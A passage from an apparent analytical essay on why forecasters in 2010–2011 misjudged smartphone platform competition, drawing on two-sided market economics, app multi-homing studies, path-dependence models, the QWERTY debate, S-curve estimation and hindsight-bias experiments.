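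The formula assumes that every buyer picks one platform, that the network benefit rises in a straight line with share, and that neither company changes its price or product in response to the other. The straight line is doubtful, since a phone with 500,000 apps is hardly worth twice as much as one with 250,000. Real markets also begin with more than two contenders of different strengths. Peitz and Sato (2025) model this case in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*. If *b* is very large (above 1.2 in this example), either platform can take the whole market, and luck in the early rounds may decide which one does.

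### Who pays, and who uses both

Companies can change these numbers through their prices. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, pointed out that a platform with two groups of customers has to decide how much to charge each, a question that earlier work on network effects had ignored. Makers of game consoles accepted losses on players and made their money from game developers, while sellers of PC operating systems charged users and gave developers tools and support.

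*Strategies for Two-Sided Markets* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2006) reports that Apple charged outside developers $10,000 for the software kits they needed for the Macintosh, while Microsoft gave its own kits away, and that Windows had six times as many applications as the Macintosh by the time of Microsoft's antitrust trial. Part of the Macintosh's trouble therefore seems to have been a pricing mistake, which a later company could avoid.

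Rochet and Tirole also showed that when one group uses several platforms, the platforms compete harder on price for the other group. If most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a shop can refuse American Express without losing many sales, so Visa gains from cutting its fees to shops. In the phone market, developers wrote for several platforms, while nearly all users carried one phone. By the same logic, Apple and Google had to compete for phone buyers but had less need to compete for developers, who could reach an iPhone owner only through Apple. Both kept 30% of the price of an app, according to Salminen and Teixeira. Microsoft also took 30%, but it had so few phone users that it had to pay developers to write for its platform.

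*Strategies for Two-Sided Markets* appeared in October 2006, three months before Apple announced the iPhone. According to the paper, a market would probably end up with a single platform if at least one group of users found it expensive to use several, network effects on that group were strong, and few users on either side wanted special features. DVDs met all three conditions. Few households would buy two players, studios didn't want to stock films in two formats, and television sets limited how much better one format could look. The manufacturers expected this and agreed on one format in 1995. American Express, by contrast, survived beside Visa with only 5% as many cards because business travellers wanted a card without a preset spending limit.

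This test gives no clear answer for phones. Carrying two phones is expensive and phone owners want apps, which suggests a single winner, but many buyers cared about a keyboard or a particular design, which suggests that more than one platform could survive. The test also requires only one group to be tied to a single platform, so a forecaster could have applied it without asking how many developers wrote for both.

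### Why the popular apps stayed on both phones

The economists Timothy Bresnahan, Joe Orsini and Pai-Ling Yin studied app developers to explain why Android and the iPhone shared the American market while the smaller platforms disappeared from it. *Platform Choice by Mobile App Developers* (2014), the earliest of their several papers, concluded that the market was unlikely to tip to one platform because developers of the most popular apps had strong reasons to supply both. Wilson had worried less than a year earlier that Android might take everything, so this conclusion was a forecast as well as an explanation, and it has held.

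Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2015), in *Demand Heterogeneity, Inframarginal Multihoming, and Platform Market Stability*, used January 2013 data on 5,000 iPhone users and 5,000 Android users. They identified 1,044 apps with a measurable audience in at least one of the two groups. They checked app stores and developers' websites by hand and found that 65% of these apps were available on both platforms. Apps popular on one platform were usually popular on the other. Apps with a measurable audience on both reached about 3% of each platform's users on average, compared with about 1% for the rest.

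Their explanation starts with the cost of writing and launching an app for a second platform. This cost is roughly the same however many people use the platform, so a developer needs a minimum number of customers there to cover it. That minimum is a larger share of the users on a small platform than on a large one.

Bresnahan and colleagues put the average cost of a launch campaign at about $500,000. If a developer spends this on each platform and earns an assumed $1 from each user, the app needs 500,000 users per platform to break even. Salminen and Teixeira list 396 million devices for Google's store, 218 million for Apple's and 11 million for Microsoft's, so the app would have to reach 0.13% of Android devices, 0.23% of Apple's or 4.5% of Microsoft's. The average app in the 2013 sample reached about 2% of a platform's users, which is well above the break-even share for Android and the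 iPhone but below it for Windows Phone.

If a tenth of Apple's users leave for Android, the break-even point on Apple's devices rises from 0.23% to 0.25%. Developers withdraw only the apps that fall between these two figures, which hardly anyone used. The apps that most people want are still far above the break-even point, so the remaining iPhone owners have little reason to switch. Blodget's chain, in which developers gradually abandon the smaller platform, therefore stops here. It continues on Windows Phone, because even popular apps there were close to the break-even point.

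Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2020), in *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition*, estimated that if the iPhone or Android gained 10% more users, the total value of its apps to users would rise by only about 0.2%. The American market would be unstable only if a 1% change in the value of the iPhone's apps changed the number of iPhone users by more than 25%, which is hard to believe.

Bresnahan and colleagues also found that when a few star apps provide most of the value, an evenly divided market becomes more stable as it grows, because those apps can be profitable on both platforms if the market is large enough. The usual theory treats all apps as equally attractive and predicts that a larger market is more likely to tip. They calculated that a market one-sixth the size of the United States would score about ten times higher on their index of instability. A third platform as large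 as Microsoft's at its peak would also push the market much closer to tipping. Evans remarked in 2014 that there was no precedent for a minority platform as large as the iPhone's, and this result gives a mechanism by which that size could help a platform survive.

The evidence has two weak points. Bresnahan and colleagues could not measure how strongly phone buyers respond to apps, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be for the market to tip and argued that the actual response was weaker. They also treated each country as a separate market, and in the 2015 paper they counted France and Germany among the countries where Android had largely won. But a developer who has already written a game for American iPhones needs only marketing and perhaps a translation to sell it in France. Their explanation for small countries works better for apps that serve one country, such as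 a bank's.

### Open against closed

So far the argument hasn't depended on which platform is open. Two papers from 2006 dealt with openness directly by modelling competition between Windows and Linux, a free operating system that anyone may change. In both, Windows is the closed platform, although the forecasters of 2011 used it as their example of an open one.

*Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) concentrates on pricing. Microsoft sets a price for users and can also charge or subsidise developers, while Linux is free to both. A company that sells both a closed platform and its main application, as Microsoft does with Windows and Office, leads in market share and profit unless more people would want the open system if everything were free. The company can cut the price of one product to sell more of the other.

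Separate companies don't coordinate their prices in this way, so a closed platform is weaker when it relies on another firm's application. If the closed and open systems barely compete and there are no switching costs, the closed system leads only when demand for the open system is less than two-thirds of demand for the closed one.

Economides and Katsamakas also found that an open platform attracts more applications than a closed one when each has a market to itself. The open platform is free, so it brings in more users, who are then willing to pay more for applications.

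The result about single ownership fits Apple poorly, even though Apple sells the phone, the system and some of the apps. In that version of the model, the company with the larger share always earns the larger profit, whereas Android took the larger share of phones and Apple earned more from them. The open platform in the model also has no owner who can set prices, but Android had Google, which could give the system away and earn money from advertising.

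*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Windows and Linux over time. New buyers arrive continually, and each operating system improves as people use it. Linux is free and improves faster with use, but Windows starts with more users. If the extra value buyers place on Windows is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and Microsoft charges $40, 60% of new buyers choose Windows. A higher price would earn Microsoft more today but would help Linux catch up. In the model, Microsoft therefore keeps its price low enough to protect its lead, and both systems survive, however fast Linux improves with use.

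Without this patience, Windows would eventually lose. It would also lose if past sales stopped counting so quickly that Microsoft could not keep a big enough lead even by giving Windows away. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat tested one implication on 2001 data from 45 countries. Pirated copies add Windows users, even though they earn Microsoft no money, so Linux should do worse where piracy is common. It did on servers, but the relationship was weak enough that chance could explain it.

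The model's mechanism doesn't apply to the iPhone either. Another copy of Windows costs Microsoft almost nothing, but Apple has to build every phone, so it could not have cut its price towards zero for long, and in fact it kept its prices high. Still, the model implies that two markets with the same products and the same early shares can end differently if one company prices for the long term and the other doesn't, which matters to anyone citing Windows as a precedent.

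### Evans's differences between PCs and phones

The differences Evans listed in May 2013 were in who bought the devices, the price gap, retail, visible design and apps. Each affects *t*, *d* or *b*, but some are better reasons than others to expect two platforms to survive.

The change from corporate to personal buyers is important. A purchasing department that orders 5,000 identical PCs replaces the tastes of 5,000 people with a single specification, which makes *t* small. When those people choose their own phones, their different tastes affect what they buy, so *t* is larger. Companies also have reasons to keep everyone on one system, such as training and shared files, so the change to personal buyers probably reduced *b*.

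Visible design helps two platforms survive only if people disagree about which design is better. If everyone prefers the look of the iPhone, design adds to Apple's advantage, *d*, and could tip the market towards Apple. Bresnahan and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a market is less likely to tip when users choose the platform they think is cool and disagree about which one that is. Evans thought cheap Android phones were a much closer substitute for expensive Android phones than for the iPhone. He concluded that if large numbers of generic Android phones crushed Apple, they would also crush anyone selling expensive Android phones.

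The price gap mainly affects *d*. Besides the operators' subsidies, Evans noted that the gap was smaller in absolute terms than the one between a Macintosh and a cheap PC. The effect of a smaller gap depends on *b*. In the worked example, halving A's advantage to 0.1 reduces its share from 75% to about 63% when *b* is 0.6, but A still takes the whole market when *b* is 0.9. A smaller price gap therefore could not have kept the iPhone in the market if network effects had been strong enough.

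Apple's high price kept many people from buying an iPhone, but it also made the average iPhone owner more valuable to developers, an effect Evans did not include in this list. Developers told Bresnahan and colleagues that iPhone owners were richer on average and that they expected to earn more from them. If an iPhone owner brings in $2 and an Android owner $1, a developer needs half as many customers on the iPhone to break even.

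Retail is the weakest item. Apple's shops and its good position in operators' stores helped people discover that they preferred an iPhone, but shops don't change how much a platform gains from having more users than its rival. Samsung could also pay for advertising and shelf space, so Apple could not count on keeping this advantage.

The last item on Evans's list, Apple's lead in apps, could have tipped the market towards Apple, just as a lead in users could have tipped it towards Android. Bresnahan and colleagues' data from four months earlier suggest instead that the market was stable because most of the important apps were already on both platforms. Evans reached the right conclusion, but his list left out this condition, which has the best evidence behind it.

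### What a forecaster could have measured in 2010

Anyone who knows the outcome can choose values of *t*, *b* and *d* that produce it. The numbers in the worked example are invented, so they are not evidence about phones. This criticism partly applies to Bresnahan and colleagues too, because they added star apps to the theory after two platforms had survived. However, they estimated the importance of those apps from data on individual apps and developers rather than choosing a value to match the platforms' market shares. Measuring the conditions before the outcome is known answers the objection, and several of them could have been measured in 2010.

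Multi-homing was the easiest of these to check. A forecaster could have listed the hundred most popular apps in each store and looked for them in the other, as Bresnahan and colleagues later did on a larger scale. This would have removed much of the uncertainty that came from not knowing *b*. In the worked example, if the forecaster knows only that *b* is between 0.3 and 0.9, A's share could be anything from 64% to 100%. If 60% of apps are on both platforms, the same range of *b* gives a share between 61% and 66%.

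The count in 2010 might have been well below the 65% of 2013, since Android's store was younger and many apps came to the iPhone first. The forecaster would therefore also have needed to know whether the count was likely to rise. Developers later told Bresnahan and colleagues that moving an app to another platform was not technically difficult and that marketing it there cost more. Salminen and Teixeira note that developers could reuse some of the code and design. A few interviews with developers in 2010 could have shown how much a second version cost.

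Asking developers about their priorities would have been less useful than counting what they were building. In a survey that Salminen and Teixeira cite, developers ranked the number of users as the most important factor in choosing a platform and revenue potential only fourth. That ranking fits Schmidt's prediction that developers would follow volume, but Flurry's count of what they were building went against that prediction.

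A forecaster in 2010 could have used sales records to find how many phones companies bought for their staff, and shop prices to find the price gap. The strength of buyers' tastes was harder to measure, but market researchers could already estimate it by offering people pairs of phones at different prices and seeing when they switched. The effect of apps on the choice of phone was harder still, and Bresnahan and colleagues could only put a limit on it even with the data from 2013. The forecaster could not have learned from any measurement how good Samsung's phones would become or whether Apple would sell a cheap one.

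With these measurements, a forecaster could have rejected the claim that the phone market had to tip, but could not have predicted the iPhone's 16% share of world sales in 2015. The forecaster could also have said in advance that multi-homing would be the wrong explanation if the iPhone collapsed while the popular apps remained on both platforms, or if Windows Phone prospered without them.

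## How much is undecided at the start of an S-curve

Measurements in 2010 could not have shown which phone system would lead or how many people would eventually buy a smartphone. In the simplest model of adoption, the choices of the first hundred buyers almost settle which system will lead. Sales figures give little indication of a market's eventual size until about half of the eventual buyers have bought.

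### A lead in the Pólya urn

*Path dependence* means that a final outcome depends on the order of early events, including accidents. Its simplest mathematical model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each added ball stands for a new adopter, and its colour stands for the product they choose. The more users a product already has, the more likely the next adopter is to choose it.

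The first adopter chooses red or black with equal probability. If the choice is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the second adopter chooses red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After ten adopters, all 11 possible splits from 10–0 to 0–10 are equally likely, and in the long run every final share is equally likely too. At the start, the market is therefore as likely to end with both sides between 40% and 60% as with one side above 90%.

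Once some adopters have chosen, the range of likely outcomes narrows quickly.

| Adopters so far | Red's expected final share | Range that holds red's final share with 90% probability | Chance that black ends ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% to 95% | 50% |
| 10, split 7 to 3 for red | 67% | 44% to 86% | 11% |
| 100, split 70 to 30 for red | 70% | 62% to 77% | less than 1 in 10,000 |

After the 7–3 split, the urn holds eight red balls and four black. Black's chance of ending ahead is 232 in 2,048, or about 11%, the same as the chance of at least eight heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin. Later choices matter less because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. One more black ball lowers red's share by five percentage points when the urn holds 12 balls, but by less than one point when it holds 102.

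The urn model supports only part of Blodget's argument about Android. An early leader will probably stay ahead, but it does not tend to take the rest of the market. The next adopter chooses red with a probability equal to red's current share, so on average that share does not change. A product with 70% of the first hundred buyers will probably finish near 70%. Reaching 100% would require stronger feedback.

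### Arthur's model of lock-in

Suppose each adopter consults two randomly chosen users instead of one, and keeps asking new pairs until both give the same answer. A product with 70% of the users now attracts 84% of the next adopters, so its share tends to rise. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of these processes, called urn models, in which a product's chance of being chosen next can differ from its share. If the feedback is strong enough and never weakens, one product's share approaches 100%, and early luck determines which one.

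The economist W. Brian Arthur had already modeled how this could happen among buyers with different tastes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. Each earlier user of a technology adds *r* to its value, for example because makers learn to improve it. A buyer who naturally prefers A gets *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> from technology A and *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub> from technology B, where *n* is the number of earlier users and *a* is larger than *b*. This buyer chooses B once B's lead in users exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Buyers of the other type follow the same rule in reverse.

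If the natural preference is worth 9.5 to both types and each earlier user adds 1, buyers follow their natural preference until one technology leads by ten users. Each new buyer is equally likely to be of either type, so until then the lead moves up or down by one at random. The lead reaches ten after 100 buyers on average. From then on, every buyer chooses the leader, and the lead keeps growing.

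The same early lead implies different odds in this model. After a 7–3 split, the trailing technology still has a 30% chance of taking the whole market, compared with an 11% chance of ending ahead in the Pólya urn, because a lead of four has not yet influenced anyone. After a 70–30 split it has no chance, because the lead has already passed ten. If buyers' preferences were ten times as strong, the market would take about 10,000 buyers to lock in, and the trailing technology would have a 48% chance after a 7–3 split. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the size of the current lead and how large a lead must be to change buyers' choices.

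Arthur used "historical small events" to mean events that an observer does not know about. His observer knows every buyer's tastes and every payoff, but not the order in which the buyers arrive. The observer can predict that one technology will take the market and can calculate the odds for each, but cannot tell which will win. Looking back, people tend to explain the result by the winner's superiority. Arthur warned against doing this with the petrol car. It gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars available. He thought that a steam car with equal development might have been as good or better.

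Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that buyers who try to anticipate each other's choices can make lock-in more likely. A forecast that enough people believe can therefore help bring about its own result. Wilson was predicting the market when he told almost 40 companies to build for Android first, but he was also influencing it slightly.

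Silicon Valley took up these ideas in the 1990s. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the Java programming language "based on Arthur's ideas". In 2011 Schmidt, by then Google's chairman, predicted that Android's volume would attract app developers.

Arthur's model fits phones less well than Schmidt's confidence implied. In the model, nobody owns a technology or sets its price, each buyer chooses only once, and each additional user adds as much value as the last. Arthur noted that if the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive. The benefits leveled off for phones because the most popular apps were soon available on both Android and the iPhone. That overlap also weakened the condition for tipping.

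### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known historical example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, worked out the QWERTY keyboard by the early 1870s for a typewriter that jammed when its typebars, the metal strips that carry the letters, collided. The typewriter sold slowly, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals then brought out typewriters without typebars, which didn't need a layout that prevented jams. Some used a keyboard whose main row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

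David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Each decision made sense by itself, but together they turned a small lead into a lasting standard. David called QWERTY "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments of the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, a layout from the 1930s, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

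The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, described the problems with a Navy study that favored Dvorak. In the study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak increased their speed by 75%, while 18 who took more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

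Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists training on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY's early rivals had fast touch typists. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that other keyboards had a fair chance and could not surpass QWERTY.

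The economist Neil Kay interpreted some of the same evidence differently. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) pointed out that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. He argued that even advantages of this size should help a product win in an ordinary competitive market unless something stands in its way.

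On these figures, the mistake, if there was one, was much smaller than David implied. Someone who spends 100 hours retraining for a 5% gain in speed needs about 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time, which is a year of full-time work rather than ten days. A beginner has no old habit to unlearn but still has a good reason to learn QWERTY, because everyone's machines use it. David's mechanism can therefore operate even if it causes only a small loss.

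Kay has since moved closer to the critics. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was close to the best solution for Sholes's machine. In the words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 in total, they count 146 pairs of consecutive letters whose typebars would sit side by side with QWERTY, and 2,358 with Dvorak. The choice of QWERTY in the 1870s was therefore no accident. But this advantage disappeared with the typebars, so it cannot explain why people still use the layout on computers.

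Whether QWERTY was inferior matters for judging markets, but a forecaster in 1885 would have wanted to know whether the winner could be predicted. The critics' evidence partly supports David on this second question. If the Caligraph and other machines were about as good, quality could not have decided the contest, which makes it more plausible that a small early lead did.

Experiments have not settled how easily people get stuck on a worse platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a study by Hossain and Morgan, who had volunteers choose repeatedly between two platforms in a laboratory. In sixty runs, the volunteers never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they raised some of the payoffs for combinations of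 choices that no group would settle on, the result no longer held. Forecasters can't easily observe such small details of a market from outside.

### The same early growth with different ceilings

The size of a market raises a different problem. Its usual description is the logistic curve, the commonest equation for an S-curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here *N(t)* is the number of users at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed of early growth, and *t0* is the midpoint, when the market is half full. *Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion* (Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova, 2019) shows that a version of the Pólya urn can also produce this curve, so the same kind of feedback may drive both the growth of a market and the contest within it.

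Two products can have almost the same early sales and very different ceilings. In the table below, both products have an *r* of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 10, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint of 14.6.

| Time *t* | Users if the ceiling is 100 | Users if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
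| 8 | 26.9 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 14 | 88 | 426 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 |

Long before the midpoint, e^(−r(t − t0)) is so large that the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately ordinary exponential growth, *K*e^(−r·t0) × e^(rt). A forecaster can estimate *r* and the product *K*e^(−r·t0) from early data, but not *K* and *t0* separately. The product is 0.67 for one curve and 0.68 for the other. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the midpoint 4.6 periods later leaves the early curve nearly unchanged.

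The only early sign of the ceiling is a slight slowdown in growth. The growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so at *t* = 4 it is 47.6% per period for the smaller market and 49.8% for the larger. One good holiday season could hide that difference. The two curves are easy to tell apart by *t* = 10, when the smaller market is already half full.

Forecasters also cannot determine the midpoint from sales records before growth begins. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct predictions often fail commercially, quotes an observer who expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed "over and over again". According to the essay, most of the success then went to Apple and Google, which entered late.

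### What happens when forecasters fit the curve anyway

Forecasters can let a computer choose the values of *K*, *r* and *t0* that best match past sales. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested this method on about 35,000 simulated data sets. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling has an error of less than 20% with 90% confidence. The need for data on half of the curve is more important than the size of the error, because a market that has come that far has already passed its fastest growth. The simulated data also came from a logistic curve, and no forecaster can be sure in advance that a market will follow one.

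In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote, after more than 15,000 fits of his own, that computer-fitted curves usually flatten too early and too low. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest plausible ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error. That is a fair defence, but an error of that size matters to anyone deciding how many factories to build.

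Marketing researchers more often use the Bass model, which the American academic Frank Bass published in 1969. In each period, the number of new adopters is

(p + qN/m)(m − N)

where *m* is the size of the market, *N* is the number who have already adopted, *p* measures how readily people adopt independently, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate earlier adopters. When *p* is zero, the model gives the logistic curve.

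Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted this model to twelve innovations and re-estimated it as they added later data. Each 10% increase in the number of adopters raised the estimated market size by about 5% and lowered the estimate of imitation by about 10%. The estimated market size was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, which would have meant that growth was about to stop.

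The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model could not be the whole explanation. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimate of market size could be 20% too low and the estimate of imitation 30% too high. In a test on six innovations, adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates drift more, because the early data contained too little information to determine even three parameters. A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can also go in the opposite direction, depending on whether the true curve is lopsided, so a forecaster can't correct the error just by adding 20% to the estimated market size.

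For phones, the ceiling mattered at least as much as how the market was divided. People bought about 300 million smartphones in 2010 and about 1.4 billion in 2015. Apple's share was about 16% in both years, so almost all of the growth in iPhone sales came from the growth of the whole market. A larger market also made the smaller platform safer, so someone who underestimated the ceiling would have been more likely to underestimate the iPhone's chance of survival.

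Better evidence about the ceiling came from outside the sales curve. The world had about five billion mobile subscriptions in 2010, but only about one in five new phones was a smartphone. A forecaster could have asked how many owners of ordinary phones would switch if a smartphone cost $100, a price Evans thought Android phones might reach within a year. Some forecasters instead take the curve's parameters from earlier products, which is itself a forecast by analogy.

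S-curves are also used to forecast how good a technology will become. In the usual account, its performance improves slowly, then quickly, then approaches a limit, at which point a newer technology overtakes it. Sood and Tellis examined how technologies had actually improved and found long periods of no progress and sudden jumps instead of a smooth curve. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough after almost 20 years to regain the lead. A flat stretch in a performance chart may therefore be a pause, and a forecaster who treats it as a limit may dismiss a technology too early.

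### The paths still open in 2010

The phone market had at least six contenders in 2010, though the comparison with Windows and the Macintosh reduced them to two. Symbian was still the largest, with more than a third of the year's smartphone sales. Android had less than a quarter, and BlackBerry and the iPhone had about 16% each. Microsoft released Windows Phone that autumn. Hewlett-Packard, then the world's largest PC maker, paid $1.2 billion for Palm and its well-reviewed system, webOS.

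Each of the weaker systems had a plausible way forward. Nokia was working with the chipmaker Intel on MeeGo, a possible successor to Symbian for its more expensive phones, and could also have adopted Android. RIM bought the software company QNX in April 2010 and used its technology to build a new BlackBerry system, but the first phones running it did not go on sale until 2013. Hewlett-Packard planned to put webOS on phones, tablets and PCs, but stopped making webOS devices in August 2011, seven weeks after its first tablet went on sale. Someone in 2010 could reasonably have doubted all of these plans, but could not have known that they would all fail.

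Symbian's fall also shows where the Pólya urn is a poor model of the phone market. Balls never leave the urn, so the model implies that a system with more than a third of a market of hundreds of millions would be almost impossible to dislodge. But by 2013 Symbian had practically disappeared from sales. Phone owners choose again every few years, and Symbian's apps gave them little reason to stay. Pioneers in other markets have lost their position too. Sood and Tellis note that Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays but Samsung became the market leader. Before treating Android's lead as decisive, a forecaster needed evidence that Android would keep its customers better than Symbian had.

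It was also unclear whether phones would run native apps, which developers write for one system, or web apps, which run in a browser on any system. Apple told developers in 2007 to write web apps for the iPhone, and opened its App Store only a year later. In 2009 Vic Gundotra, a Google vice-president, argued publicly that the browser would beat app stores. Facebook built much of its iPhone app with web technology, found it too slow and replaced it with a native version in August 2012.

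If web apps had become good enough to replace native ones, the market could have had a different structure. Every phone with a modern browser would have had nearly the same software, so a larger system would have had little advantage in apps, and webOS or Windows Phone might have survived on design or price. Wilson's expectation that phones would have the economics of the web would also have been more plausible. The PC precedent was little help in predicting whether web apps would win, because most important PC programs in the 1990s ran on the machine itself.

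Mobile operators might have kept control of the market as well. They dealt directly with customers, subsidized handsets and chose which phones to promote. Google tried to bypass them in January 2010 by selling the Nexus One on its own website, but closed the online store within months. In February 2010, 24 operators announced a common system for distributing apps to any phone. If it had succeeded, the operators might have collected the commission that went to Apple and Google, and developers would have had less reason to care which operating system a customer used. The project achieved little, and the operators closed it in 2012.

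Part of Android's lead in the survey behind Blodget's "dead in water" article reflected AT&T's iPhone contract rather than buyers' preferences. AT&T was the only American operator that sold the iPhone until February 2011, and its larger rival Verizon had advertised Android phones heavily since late 2009. The survey covered the three months to the end of February 2011, and Verizon's customers could buy an iPhone from their own operator for less than three weeks of that period.

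## Experiments on hindsight bias

It now takes some effort to imagine that Symbian, webOS or the web browser could have taken over the phone market, although people in 2010 had reasons to consider all three. This difficulty is an example of hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. The bias is a particular problem for people who forecast from precedents, because they already know how those precedents ended.

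### One war with four likely outcomes

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a paper that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from this description. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave the outcome, which was different for each group and therefore false for three of them. Each group had about 20 students.

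| Outcome of the war | Probability given by students who knew no outcome | Probability given by students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of these outcomes could happen. The same description seemed to support whichever ending the students had read.

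Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave 24 comparisons. Knowing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the estimated odds.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the importance of a statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, people cite Apple's insistence on making both the device and its software as the reason the Macintosh lost and as the reason the iPhone makes so much money.

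The students were mostly unaware of this effect or unable to undo it. Fischhoff told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, but the average shift fell only to 9.2 points. He also asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who did not. Anyone who now judges what Blodget should have known in 2011 also has to set aside a known outcome.

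### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's visits

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested whether people remember their own forecasts correctly. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after a trip, about 120 of them were asked, without warning, to write down their original estimates from memory. They also said which events they thought had happened.

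For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered giving those events lower probabilities, close to what chance would produce.

The students forgot most of their surprises. They reported that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible took place, as did 16% of those they had rated at 5%. But hardly any event happened that they *remembered* rating below 30%. Fischhoff and Beyth explained why this can stop people learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% may resolve to prepare better for events rated at 50%, and will then be surprised again by the next event rated at 30%.

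### When changing one's mind is correct

Some of this apparent bias could be sensible learning. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color. If the fifth ball is blue, the observer should conclude that blue was more likely than it had seemed. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of drawing blue rises from 50% to 57%.

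The same calculation shows how much one precedent should change a forecast. Suppose someone has no idea how often a product like the Macintosh ends up with a small share of its market. After seeing it happen once, in PCs, they should raise the probability for the next such market from 50% to 67%. If the iPhone then avoids that fate, the estimate should return to 50%. Both steps assume that the outcome has the same underlying probability in each market, which anyone making a historical comparison has to show.

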